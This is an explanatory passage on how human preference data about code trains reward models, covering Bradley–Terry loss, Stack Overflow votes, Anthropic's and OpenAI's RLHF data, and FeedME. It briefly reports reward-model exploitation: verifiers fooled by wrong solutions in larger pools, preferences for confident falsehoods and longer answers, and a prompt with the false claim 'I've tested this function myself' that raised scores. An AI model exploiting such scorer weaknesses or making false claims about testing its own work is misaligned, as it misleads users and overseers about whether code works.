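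Monperrus also argued that which patch is better depends on what the patch is for. If a system suggests patches to a programmer, the programmer has to understand them, and even a partial fix may help. If the system repairs software automatically while it runs, the patch has to work, but it may be temporary and need not be readable. Asking people to act as code reviewers provides part of this context. He thought that without such a context, the question of which patch is more acceptable could have no answer.

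Other researchers gave people tasks instead of asking for their opinions. Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) tested how well over 150 participants understood 40 patches for 32 real defects. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues studied the use of generated patches to help people debug. These experiments measure whether a patch is useful, but they require more work from each participant than a simple choice does.

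PAR selected candidate patches by the number of tests they passed. Kim and colleagues asked people to judge only the resulting patches, so those opinions did not influence what PAR produced.

### Rating one piece at a time

A researcher can also have people score each piece of code separately and compare the scores afterwards. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) had 120 computer science students rate 100 short extracts of Java from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). They deliberately did not define readability, telling the students only that it was their own judgement of how easy the code was to understand. Each extract had three simple statements and ran to about eight lines. With so little context, the ratings would depend more on features such as layout and naming than on the difficulty of the problem the program solved.

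The students earned $5 each, and the first fifty to start earned $10. The higher payment depended on when they started, so it gave them no reason to rush. They all saw the extracts in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the same extracts for everyone. Casalnuovo's random order spread such effects across the pairs.

Ratings let a judge score two extracts equally, but people use scales differently. If one student gives two extracts scores of 2 and 4 and another gives them 3 and 5, their scores differ even though both find the second extract more readable. Buse and Weimer therefore looked mainly at the order in which people ranked the extracts. They averaged the 120 scores for each extract and measured how well each student's ranking matched the average, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The mean was 0.55, so the students agreed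 considerably, but not completely, about which extracts were more readable.

Next, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether an extract's average score was high or low. They used simple features such as line length, the number of names per line and the number of blank lines, and the best classifiers were right for 75% to 80% of extracts. The scores from one of them had a correlation of 0.71 with the students' average, compared with 0.55 for the typical student. The classifier had an advantage, because it was trained to predict the average, while each student gave a personal opinion. Still, once enough people have scored the code, a program trained on their scores can stand in for them, as reward models do when trained on comparisons.

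Buse and Weimer applied their classifier to existing software and found that functions with low readability scores were more likely to have been changed to fix bugs. The score correlated at most weakly with a standard measure of complexity, so it was not just a measure of how complicated a function was. Low readability may still not have caused the bugs, since a careless programmer could write code that is both hard to read and wrong.

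Later researchers questioned how well an average score represents individual programmers. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu called the mean scores "arguably reliable" but described readability as subjective. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) argues that classifiers trained on such averages neglect differences between developers. Scores from existing readability models also had only a limited correlation with human evaluations of AI-generated code in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), for which 390 programmers assessed 120 Java extracts.

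### Grading the output of code models

By 2022, researchers were asking programmers to grade code that language models had written. Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues used such grades to check BLEU and similar automatic measures in *Out of the BLEU* (2022). They took 472 short Python problems from CoNaLa, a dataset built from Stack Overflow, and collected answers from five models, including Codex. They recruited 16 computer science researchers as graders, from among colleagues and through Twitter. The graders saw one answer at a time and did not know whether a model or a person had written it.

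The scale ran from 0 to 4. An irrelevant answer got 0. An answer got 1 if it contained something relevant but writing the code from scratch would be easier, 2 if it needed significant changes but was still useful, 3 if it needed only a small change, and 4 if it solved the problem. The grades below 4 thus depended on how much work the answer would save.

This gives partial credit, which a unit test does not. Suppose the task is to remove the entries with the value `None` from a dictionary `d`. The researchers compared these two answers:

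```python
print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))
list(d.values())
```

The first snippet has an extra bracket and would also remove zeros, but a programmer could fix it quickly. The second loses the keys and returns all the values, including every `None`. Both fail the tests, though the first is much closer to what the user wants.

The researchers used an algorithm to combine the grades for each answer, then converted the results to a scale of 0 to 100. Codex scored 59.9, and the best of the older models scored 40.1. BLEU gave them nearly equal scores, 33.0 and 33.1, partly because it can reward wrong answers. When the task was to join the strings in the list `['a', 'b', 'c']`, one model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which got a BLEU score of 48 even though it doesn't join anything and gets one of the strings wrong. CodeBLEU, a version designed for code, also failed to separate some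 models that the graders ranked differently. ChrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, agreed with the graders more often.

Each answer received about 4.5 grades on average. The researchers cited an earlier estimate that a stable score for a single answer requires at least 15 grades, so they used the grades only to compare models across the whole set of problems. A few grades per answer can show that Codex is generally better than an older model, but not which of two particular answers is better.

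Four graders also judged two models' code for cards from the game Hearthstone. They saw a picture of each card and decided whether the code represented it correctly, which required knowledge of the game as well as Python. Two of the graders had played for at least three years, and the other two learned the rules from manuals and videos. The grades were not enough to establish which model was better, although the models' BLEU scores differed significantly.

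Evtikhiev and colleagues graded models after training and used the grades to evaluate the measures, so the grades did not affect what the models wrote. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) later listed reinforcement learning among the ways to adapt code models to what developers find readable.

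## Turning comparisons into a score

The choices and grades in these studies covered only code that people had looked at, so developers use a reward model to score answers that nobody has judged. But a comparison records only which answer a judge preferred, so developers need a formula that relates the scores of two answers to the choice between them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the study of matches between players. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives the reward model's loss from it in a few steps. Each option i has a hidden strength p_i, which is a positive number. The chance that a judge prefers i to j is i's share of their combined strength:

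P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An option with three times the strength of its rival therefore wins three times out of four. A neural network can produce negative numbers as well as positive ones, so we write the strength as p = e^r and let the network produce r, the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i))

which depends only on the difference between the scores. Training looks for scores that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, and for one comparison it is

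L = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

where "good" means the answer that the judge preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in score.

Suppose the reward model gives the loop version of the function that removes duplicates a score of 1.2 and the dictionary version 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a judge will prefer the loop. If the judge chooses the loop, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the judge chooses the dictionary version, the loss is 1.17. This less expected choice also has more effect on training, because the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training adjusts the two scores, is 0.69 instead of 0.31.

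If seven judges in ten prefer the loop, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If all ten prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The difference therefore reflects how consistently judges prefer one answer, which may have little to do with how much better it is. Untidy indentation that everyone notices can produce a larger difference than a serious bug that half the judges miss.

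Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the final layer, which would normally predict the next token, with one that turns the network's representation of the last token into a single number. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) did much the same and found that marking the end of each text with a special token helped, perhaps because one or two extra words can reverse the meaning of an answer. On comparisons of summaries, all but the smallest of its reward models predicted probabilities that closely matched how often people preferred each summary.

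A score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same request. Adding five to the score of every answer to a request doesn't change the predicted choices, so we cannot determine from the comparisons which set of scores is right. A sorting function and a web page that both score 1.2 may not be equally good, and a program with a positive score may not work.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions that often fail, including that one number can represent a preference and that it doesn't matter who the judge is. Suppose three programmers rank programs A, B and C from best to worst, and their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The model's best fit gives all three programs the same score, as if everyone thought they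 were equally good.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that the Bradley–Terry formula is not essential, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order and an ordinary classifier can be trained to do that. The right order is enough for picking the best of several answers. But reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores, so two reward models that agree on the order can still train a model differently.

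### Filtering, choosing and rewarding

The simplest use of the score is to filter a collection of example programs before supervised fine-tuning, discarding those that score lowest. Scores for different requests may not be comparable, so it is safer to discard the lowest-scoring programs for each request than to apply one cut-off to the whole collection.

The score can also select an answer while the model is in use. The model generates k answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model does not change, but each request takes k times as much computation. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain that selecting code by running tests instead is often impractical because the user may have no tests, the program may depend on unfinished code or software that is not installed, and an unchecked program could delete files.

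Finally, the score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the model writes a group of answers to each request. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If three answers score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.7, −0.1 and −0.6. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. Adding five to all three scores would leave these differences unchanged, so this version avoids the problem of comparing scores between requests.

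Choosing or rewarding answers for their high scores can favor answers that the reward model overrates. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained models called verifiers to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. *V-STaR* (2024) describes these verifiers as a type of reward model. A verifier's choices improved as it chose from more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that could fool the verifier.

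### Comparisons made by tests

Askell and colleagues studied when a reward model is worth the extra effort over imitation learning, their term for supervised fine-tuning on good examples alone. One of their experiments used code, with unit tests replacing human judges.

The researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions from public GitHub repositories, each with tests that ran at least half of its lines. They kept only each function's definition and docstring. Each of their code models with up to 13 billion parameters then wrote eight versions of every function, and the researchers ran all the available tests on them. They paired passing and failing versions of the same function. They left the original human code out of the pairs because a reward model might otherwise have learned to recognise human code instead of correct code.

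They trained a reward model on the pairs and an imitation model on the passing programs. A code model then wrote 100 new versions of each function set aside for testing. They ranked these versions by the reward model's score and, separately, by the imitation model's average log-probability per token. In each comparison, the model that wrote the versions and the models that ranked them were the same size.

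The measure was how often the highest-ranked of k programs was correct. In the earlier example, a model writes five versions of a function and two pass. Suppose a method ranks the passing versions first and fourth. With k = 2, there are ten possible pairs. The first-ranked version is in four of them, and the fourth ranks higher in one more, its pair with the fifth. The method therefore chooses a working program 50% of the time. A perfect ranking would reach 70%, the same as pass@2, and choosing at random would give 40%.

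The reward model did about as well as the imitation model. For some model sizes, the reward model's choices got worse as k grew, which Askell and colleagues called a robustness failure. They left out their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, because generating so many programs with it would have taken too much computing power.

The reward model was clearly better on three other tasks. The first was comparing summaries, with 64,000 training pairs that Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had judged. The second was HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a described event, and the third was judging which of two scenarios was more pleasant for the person in it. The two methods performed similarly on Lambada, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and on four yes-or-no tests of moral judgement.

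### Binary and graded quality

Askell and colleagues explained this pattern by the type of judgement involved. A program either passes its tests or fails, while summaries vary in quality by degrees. A passing program is a reasonable example to imitate, whatever failing program it is paired with. But the better of two summaries may still be poor, and a model trained to imitate it learns to write poor summaries. Imitating only the best summaries would avoid this but leave little training data. A reward model can use every pair because it learns from the difference between the two summaries.

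Another explanation they gave, specific to the code result, was that imitation had an unusually good start. Their code models had already trained on 100 billion tokens of Python before the experiment began. A model with that much training may already give correct programs higher probabilities, leaving a reward model little to add.

The other binary tasks do little to decide between these explanations. For the moral tests, the researchers made each pair by attaching the right and wrong labels to the same text. Imitating the right label is then almost the same as learning to classify the text, so a difference between the two methods would have been surprising. Lambada is more like the code task, since the model has to produce an answer. But as the researchers acknowledged, it also closely resembles the text prediction that language models are trained on from the start. So imitation also had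 a strong start in both of the binary tasks that required the model to write something.

Two months earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had obtained a very different result with labels that were also binary. They paid freelancers and workers at Surge AI to write 8,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and used 7,500 for training. They fine-tuned a language model on the solutions, used it to generate 100 new solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a verifier on these labels. For each test problem, the model generated 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

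This gain suggests that binary labels alone do not make a reward model useless. Askell and colleagues attributed the difference to data, arguing that imitation was weaker in mathematics because the models had trained on only thousands of problems. Yet Cobbe and colleagues found that the verifier gave no benefit with small training sets and helped considerably with larger ones, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple shortage of data. The explanation could still be right, because a verifier needs data too, and 7,500 problems are few compared with half a million functions.

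Cobbe and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned model one attempt at each problem but let the verifier choose from 100, whereas Askell and colleagues let both methods choose from the same 100 programs. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from having many attempts, and a simpler way of choosing among them might have produced part of that gain. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with Codex on HumanEval, where just picking the program with the highest average probability scored 6.8 percentage points higher than a single attempt.

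Inala and colleagues tested more directly whether finer labels help with code. They had Codex and three smaller models write 100 programs for each of thousands of contest and interview problems, then ran the programs on tests. They used the results to train small models, called rankers, to predict a program's outcome without running it. One ranker predicted only whether the program was correct. Another also distinguished programs that would crash from those that would run but give a wrong answer, and others predicted more specific errors, such as the use of an undefined variable or a list of the wrong length.

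On 600 problems that Codex could solve at least once in 100 attempts, the best ranker raised Codex's success rate from 26% to 39.6%. On 5,000 harder test problems, the rate rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%. On HumanEval, it rose from 26.3% to 32.3%. This 6-point gain is close to the 6.8 points that Chen and colleagues got from probabilities alone, although they used a different version of Codex. Inala and colleagues compared their rankers with a random choice, so their results don't contradict Askell and colleagues' finding that a trained scorer adds little to a good imitation model.

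The finer labels helped. For Codex, the ranker with three outcomes worked best, and the rankers trained only on correct and incorrect labels did worse, especially with programs from the smaller models, where failures far outnumbered successes. This supports the idea that pass or fail labels give a ranker too little information to learn from. But error types don't grade quality, since a program that crashes because of one misspelt name may be closer to correct than one that runs and solves the wrong problem.

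A strong imitation baseline therefore seems the better explanation for the weak result with code, though no experiment in the study varied the baseline and the type of label separately. The result is also weak evidence about human comparisons of code, because no person judged any of the pairs. Askell and colleagues remarked that code quality seems to be a continuum even though passing tests is not. They did not have programmers compare working programs for readability, but such judgements would resemble the comparisons of summaries, where the reward model did well.

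### Votes as free comparisons

Commissioned comparisons are expensive, and workers may not be skilled enough to make them well. Askell and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers make about 6,000 comparisons between general language models of various sizes. The workers preferred the model with 52 billion parameters to the one with 13 billion only 55% of the time. The researchers doubted that the two models were so close, and blamed the result on the workers' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly.

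They therefore looked for judgements that people had already made for free. They added a stage called preference model pre-training, in which the reward model first trains on millions of pairs from public websites and then on a small set of pairs that match the task. Their largest source was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. For an answer whose upvotes are not negative, they calculated

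score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer

and they gave answers with negative votes a score of −1. They then picked two answers to the same question with different scores and treated the one with the higher score as better.

The logarithm makes extra votes count for less on answers that already have many. An answer with three votes scores 2 and beats an answer with one vote, which scores 1. But answers with 100 and 103 votes both score 7 and cannot form a pair. An accepted answer with 10 votes and an unaccepted answer with 20 both score 4, so they cannot form a pair either.

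This gave 5.8 million training pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit, where the researchers paired comments on the same post and used their upvote counts directly. The remaining 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored text counted as better than the vandalised version.

They then made the pairs binary. Suppose answer A has a higher score than answer B. Instead of training the model to score A above B, they put a label in front of each answer and made two new pairs:

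- "good" followed by A is better than "bad" followed by A
- "bad" followed by B is better than "good" followed by B

Each new pair contains only one of the two answers, so the model learns whether "good" or "bad" suits that answer and never compares the two answers directly. An answer with 20 votes is labeled "good" if the other answer has 3 votes and "bad" if the other has 100.

The researchers tested the method on summaries, HellaSwag and the moral tests, none of which involved code. They trained the models further on small sets of pairs for these tests and averaged the results. With 500 pairs, pre-training on votes and edits clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. Binary pre-training worked better than pre-training on the original ranked pairs, by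 an average of 5% at 500 pairs and 2% at 5,000.

The advantage of binary pairs surprised some of the researchers, since they had just found reward models most useful on ranked data. They suspected that a detailed ranking from one website might conflict with the ranking needed later, so the model would first have to unlearn it. To test this, they put 676 made-up symbols in a random order and trained reward models on scrambled versions of that order, then on the correct one. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the model needed afterwards, and with enough scrambling it did worse than a model with no pre-training. A model that had first learned only which symbols belonged to the top half did about as well as one first trained on a moderately scrambled order.

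The pre-training also worked poorly unless the model learned to imitate the better text in each pair at the same time. The researchers thought a model trained only to tell the texts apart might rely on trivial features such as length. They did not use reinforcement learning in this paper, but Bai and colleagues used the same pre-training for Anthropic's RLHF assistant in 2022. *CodePMP* later replaced the votes with pairs of model-written programs.

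### What a vote on a programming answer measures

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) explains that Stack Overflow asks people to vote for answers they find useful. A voter may have had the same problem as the asker and may have run the code. Hired judges usually lack this context, which Monperrus thought they needed to say which patch was better.

Votes seem to contain some information about whether code works. Wang and colleagues pre-trained reward models on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and then on commissioned comparisons. They used two sets of problems with previously checked answers to test whether the models could pick the correct program from a pair. The table gives the accuracy of their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, corrected for length and formatting.

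| Commissioned comparisons | Problems | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | MBPP with extra tests | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| About 7,000 | Variants of HumanEval | 60.8% | 69.3% |
| About 800,000 | MBPP with extra tests | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| About 800,000 | Variants of HumanEval | 72.2% | 73.5% |

The votes added more than eight percentage points when commissioned comparisons were scarce, but very little when those comparisons were plentiful. That is a large benefit for a laboratory without much money for human judges.

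But votes are a poor guide to security. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) found that insecure answers on Stack Overflow had higher scores and more views than secure ones. Of 536 accepted answers on security topics, 239 (45%) were insecure, as were 26 of 72 posts by users with very high reputations. An insecure program can do what the user asked, and the user may never notice the weakness. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* found that insecure answers with a security warning scored higher than those without one, possibly because popular answers have more readers who might spot a problem. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to prefer insecure code, and the extra point for an accepted answer would reinforce this.

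Votes also depend on how many people see an answer. An early answer has more time to collect votes than a better one written a year later, and many of its voters never see the later answer. Researchers create the comparison afterward by pairing the two answers, whereas Casalnuovo's workers saw both versions of a line before choosing.

The winning answers in Wang and colleagues' data tended to be longer. Early in training, their reward model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. The second figure improved with more training, but the model's choices still followed length more closely than the voters' choices did. A longer answer may be better because it explains the code, or it may just contain more text, and the vote counts don't show which.

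## What the first RLHF assistants learned about code from general raters

The comparisons behind the first RLHF assistants came from people who were mostly asking about things other than code, whereas votes on Stack Overflow come from people who want working code. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI each relied mainly on a few dozen paid workers to judge a model's answers to general requests, very few of which involved code. Both nevertheless reported that their models had become better at some coding tasks.

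### Anthropic's choice between two answers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons through a chat window. Workers asked for help with any text-based task, saw two answers from the same model or from two different ones, and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Conversations continued after a choice, so each produced about four comparisons. In a second version of the task, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two.

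Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers threw out the comparisons with the weakest preference, which removed many of the near-ties that Casalnuovo's forced choice had recorded as preferences. But they treated the rest alike, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

The first answers came from a model with 52 billion parameters that the researchers had trained to behave as if it always had a prompt showing a helpful assistant. They later used better models to write the answers:

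| Source of the answers | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| First model, showing only the answer a reward model scored highest, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

There were about 162,000 comparisons in total. In the last phase, some workers could also edit an answer, and the researchers recorded the edited version as better than the original. These pairs made up less than 10% of the last 22,000 comparisons.

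The researchers began with workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was varied and sophisticated. They guessed that someone who wrote well and led the model into interesting discussions would also judge its answers well, and writing was easier to check than judgement. They hired more people through Upwork, who eventually made up about half of a regular group of around 30. The Mechanical Turk workers still supplied 80% to 85% of that group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they were paid per task, which encouraged quick conversations.

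Good writing may well be a sign of good judgement about prose, but it is weak evidence of an ability to read code. The published survey of the workers covers their age and education, among other things, but not their programming experience. The researchers suggested testing helpfulness with tasks such as rewriting a text in another style, summarising a long document and writing something paragraph by paragraph, but none of their suggestions involved code.

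Bai and colleagues did not select workers for agreement, and when they checked about 320 comparisons afterwards, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. They called this poor compared with studies such as Stiennon's, although they suspected the sample was unrepresentative. Their largest reward model agreed with them slightly more often than the workers did, perhaps because it had averaged out some of the workers' quirks, as Buse and Weimer's readability classifier seems to have done.

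When the researchers tried having workers review one another's conversations, people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to say which answer was better. If the researchers had selected workers for agreement, someone who kept asking difficult programming questions might therefore have looked unreliable.

The workers probably missed many errors. The researchers instructed them to check facts and not to reward false statements, but did not expect much checking, and the workers often preferred answers with dead web links. Finding a bug usually takes much longer than clicking a link. The reward models had a similar weakness. In one test, they strongly preferred a confident account of American presidential elections, which wrongly said that a candidate needs 250 electoral votes, to an answer that admitted not knowing. The researchers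 had written both answers, so the test was unlike anything in the reward models' training data. Still, a fluent explanation of a faulty program could plausibly mislead a judge in the same way.

### Testing the result on HumanEval

Anthropic never told its workers to test the model's coding, and the researchers thought most of the workers had little coding expertise. The comparisons therefore contained no significant amount of code, and neither did the requests used in reinforcement learning. This made code a good test of whether training on general conversation carries over to a skill the workers had hardly seen.

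Bai and colleagues started with models given extra training on Python from GitHub. They applied the same RLHF training they used for their chat models, then compared HumanEval scores with and without RLHF. It generally lowered pass@1 for the smaller models and raised it for the larger ones. The researchers left out the 3-billion-parameter model because they had trouble keeping its training stable.

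RLHF might have caused the improvement only by having the same effect as a better temperature setting. Temperature controls how often a language model picks less likely tokens, and RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, much as lowering the temperature does. Less variety often raises pass@1, because the model gives its most likely answer more often, but it can lower pass@100, where varied attempts give more chances of success.

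To rule this out for the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested it with and without RLHF at five temperatures, each with two values of a related setting that excludes very unlikely tokens. At every k they tested, from 1 to 100, they compared the best of each model's ten results, and the RLHF model always scored higher. They chose the settings on HumanEval itself, which makes both models' scores higher than they would be on new problems, but they tried the same ten combinations for both.

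Even so, Bai and colleagues described the improvement as modest. For many values of k, a prompt alone raised the base code model's score slightly more than RLHF did, without using any of the comparisons. The prompt described a helpful, honest assistant and showed it in several short conversations, including a couple about code. It then presented the HumanEval problem as a user's request and began the assistant's reply with the false claim "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct". A language model continues text, and correct code is more likely to follow that claim than to follow a bare docstring.

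Anthropic also tested its RLHF models on prompts that contained faulty code. Chen and colleagues had found that Codex writes worse programs after seeing bugs, since it continues in the style of what came before. The RLHF models did no better than the base code models on these prompts, even after the researchers tried different temperatures. If RLHF had taught the models to aim for working code, we would expect them to have written better programs than the base models despite the earlier bugs.

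The researchers also measured the average log-probability per token that their models gave to popular and unpopular answers on Stack Overflow. The RLHF models favoured the popular answers by a wider margin than the base code models did, although they were worse at predicting both kinds. They may have gained this apparent skill at judging programming answers by learning what voters on programming sites like, with no help from the paid workers. Their reward models had been through Anthropic's pre-training on website votes, much of it from Stack Exchange.

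### OpenAI's rankings

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They screened candidates more formally than Anthropic did, but none of the tests concerned programming. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which were rated for tact, and the researchers looked for an average of 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

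The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same companies but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to explain the labellers' consistency. Anthropic's 63% is the rate at which its workers agreed with its researchers, and the workers judged conversations of their own choosing, so the two laboratories' figures are a poor basis for comparing the quality of their workers.

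Instead of showing a labeller two answers, OpenAI showed between four and nine and asked for a ranking. Suppose a labeller ranks four versions of the function that removes duplicates: first the loop, then the dictionary version, then `list(set(items))`, then one that crashes. The loop beats three others, the dictionary version beats two, and the set version beats one, which makes six comparisons. In general, K answers give

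K(K − 1) / 2

comparisons, so a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model's training data included 33,207 requests. Depending on how many answers the labellers ranked for each, that amounts to between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

The comparisons from one ranking overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons. If the labeller misreads the dictionary version, all three comparisons that involve it may be wrong. The overlap also made the reward model overfit when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together. Each answer appeared several times in a single pass through the data, and the model learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not apply to new ones. The researchers solved this by processing all the comparisons for a request together and averaging their losses, which also saved computation because the model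 had to read each answer only once.

The consistency of one person's ranking is partly an effect of the format, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle of preferences. OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons to save money, so the rankings usually don't show whether a second person would have chosen a different order.

### How much of OpenAI's data was code

Ouyang and colleagues described code as a "tiny minority" of their fine-tuning data but did not give a figure. They sorted customers' requests into ten types of use, the largest of which were generating text (45.6%), open-ended questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%). There was no category for code, though requests about code could fall under the others. One of the paper's example classification requests shows some Java and asks what language it is written in, which a labeller could answer without being able to tell whether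 the program worked.

The labellers probably judged even less code than they received, because their instructions were generally to skip items that called for expertise they lacked. They probably did not write much code either. Labellers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 requests used for supervised fine-tuning, and half of the answers to those requests were 18 tokens or shorter, which is too short even for a loop that removes duplicates. Half of the answers to customers' requests were 39 tokens or shorter.

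There is also little evidence that InstructGPT was better with code than GPT-3. The researchers gave an example but did not measure this ability. They showed both models a function that calculates binomial coefficients, the numbers of ways to choose r things from n, and asked what its list C was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options and did not pick one. InstructGPT answered that the list stored values of the binomial coefficient as the function went through the values of n and r. The researchers noted that this was not quite correct. The list holds part of one row of Pascal's triangle, which the function updates n times while r stays fixed.

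Ouyang and colleagues chose the question to illustrate the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but they did not hand-pick the answers. GPT-3 answered the question about half the time, so it had some of the necessary ability but often treated the text as something to continue. They concluded cautiously that training on human judgements could in some cases carry over to inputs that nobody had supervised. Their example is about explaining code, so it doesn't show whether InstructGPT wrote better programs than GPT-3.

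### FeedME

OpenAI did not train all its instruction-following models with RLHF. It used RLHF for text-davinci-003 but a method called FeedME for text-davinci-002, according to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post that draws on an index of models OpenAI later published for researchers. FeedME was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a copy of OpenAI's documentation, also lists text-davinci-002 as trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

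FeedME lies between ordinary supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Suppose a model writes four versions of the function that removes duplicates and a labeller rates them 7, 7, 4 and 1. The three methods would use people's work differently:

| Method | What people do | What the model learns from | What happens to a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Write a version of the function | The version they wrote | Nobody collects one |
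| FeedME | Write versions, and rate the model's | The written versions and the two rated 7 | The developers discard the versions rated 4 and 1 |
| RLHF | Compare the model's versions | New answers that a reward model scores | It helps to teach the reward model what to score low |

With FeedME, as with RLHF, people don't have to write every answer, and the model learns partly from text that models have produced. But the model is still trained to imitate a fixed set of examples, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because there is no reward model, a rating affects only the answer that the labeller saw, and training doesn't use the difference between a 4 and a 1. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of filtering to choose problems for Codex-S, but with unit tests instead of a person's rating.

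That substitution could be a problem with code. If a labeller overlooks a bug and gives a program 7 out of 7, the model is trained to reproduce the bug. In RLHF, the same mistake would be one comparison among many thousands, and other judgements might outweigh it. But if most labellers overlook that kind of bug, the reward model won't learn to penalise it. It is not publicly known how much of the FeedME data was code, or whether any of its raters were programmers.

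OpenAI's model names obscured the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF. According to *GPT is something really wide*, an informal summary of the documentation, OpenAI called text-davinci-002 and several other fine-tuned models InstructGPT models, although it had not trained them quite as the InstructGPT paper described. Some readers therefore mistook text-davinci-002 for the paper's RLHF model. The forum post *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* accuses the company of deceiving people about this. A reply disputes that OpenAI explicitly lied but agrees that the documentation was easy to misread. Anyone who used text-davinci-002 in 2022 to study the effects of RLHF was studying a different method.

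text-davinci-002 also seems to have had a great deal of programming knowledge before any labeller rated its answers. *GPT is something really wide* links it to code-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI's documentation describes as optimised for code completion, and the likely relation is that OpenAI built the first on the second. The summary paraphrases loosely, so it is weak evidence for the exact relation. But a set of notes called *GPT-3.5* quotes the index as describing the whole GPT-3.5 series, to which text-davinci-002 belonged, as trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

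### Why the models improved

Human judgement of code probably doesn't explain Anthropic's improvement on HumanEval, since the workers judged almost no code. The votes used to pre-train the reward models may have contributed, though Bai and colleagues thought this data contained at most a small amount of code. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a reward model that was not pre-trained on the votes.

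Training on Python cannot be the whole explanation either, because the model had already completed that training before RLHF, when it scored lower. But RLHF on general conversation included very little code, so almost everything the model knew about programming must have come from its earlier training. The prompt results also support this. The prompt raised the model's score slightly more than RLHF did without changing its parameters, so the base code model could already solve more problems than it usually did.

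The remaining explanation is better instruction following, which Bai and colleagues also presumed. A HumanEval docstring can be read as a request for a working function, or as the start of an ordinary GitHub file, which may continue with careless or unfinished code. RLHF and the prompt would both push the model towards the first reading. This push was limited, since models given buggy prompts still followed the style of the bad code. RLHF also lowered the smaller models' scores on most of the language tests, so their decline was not specific to code.

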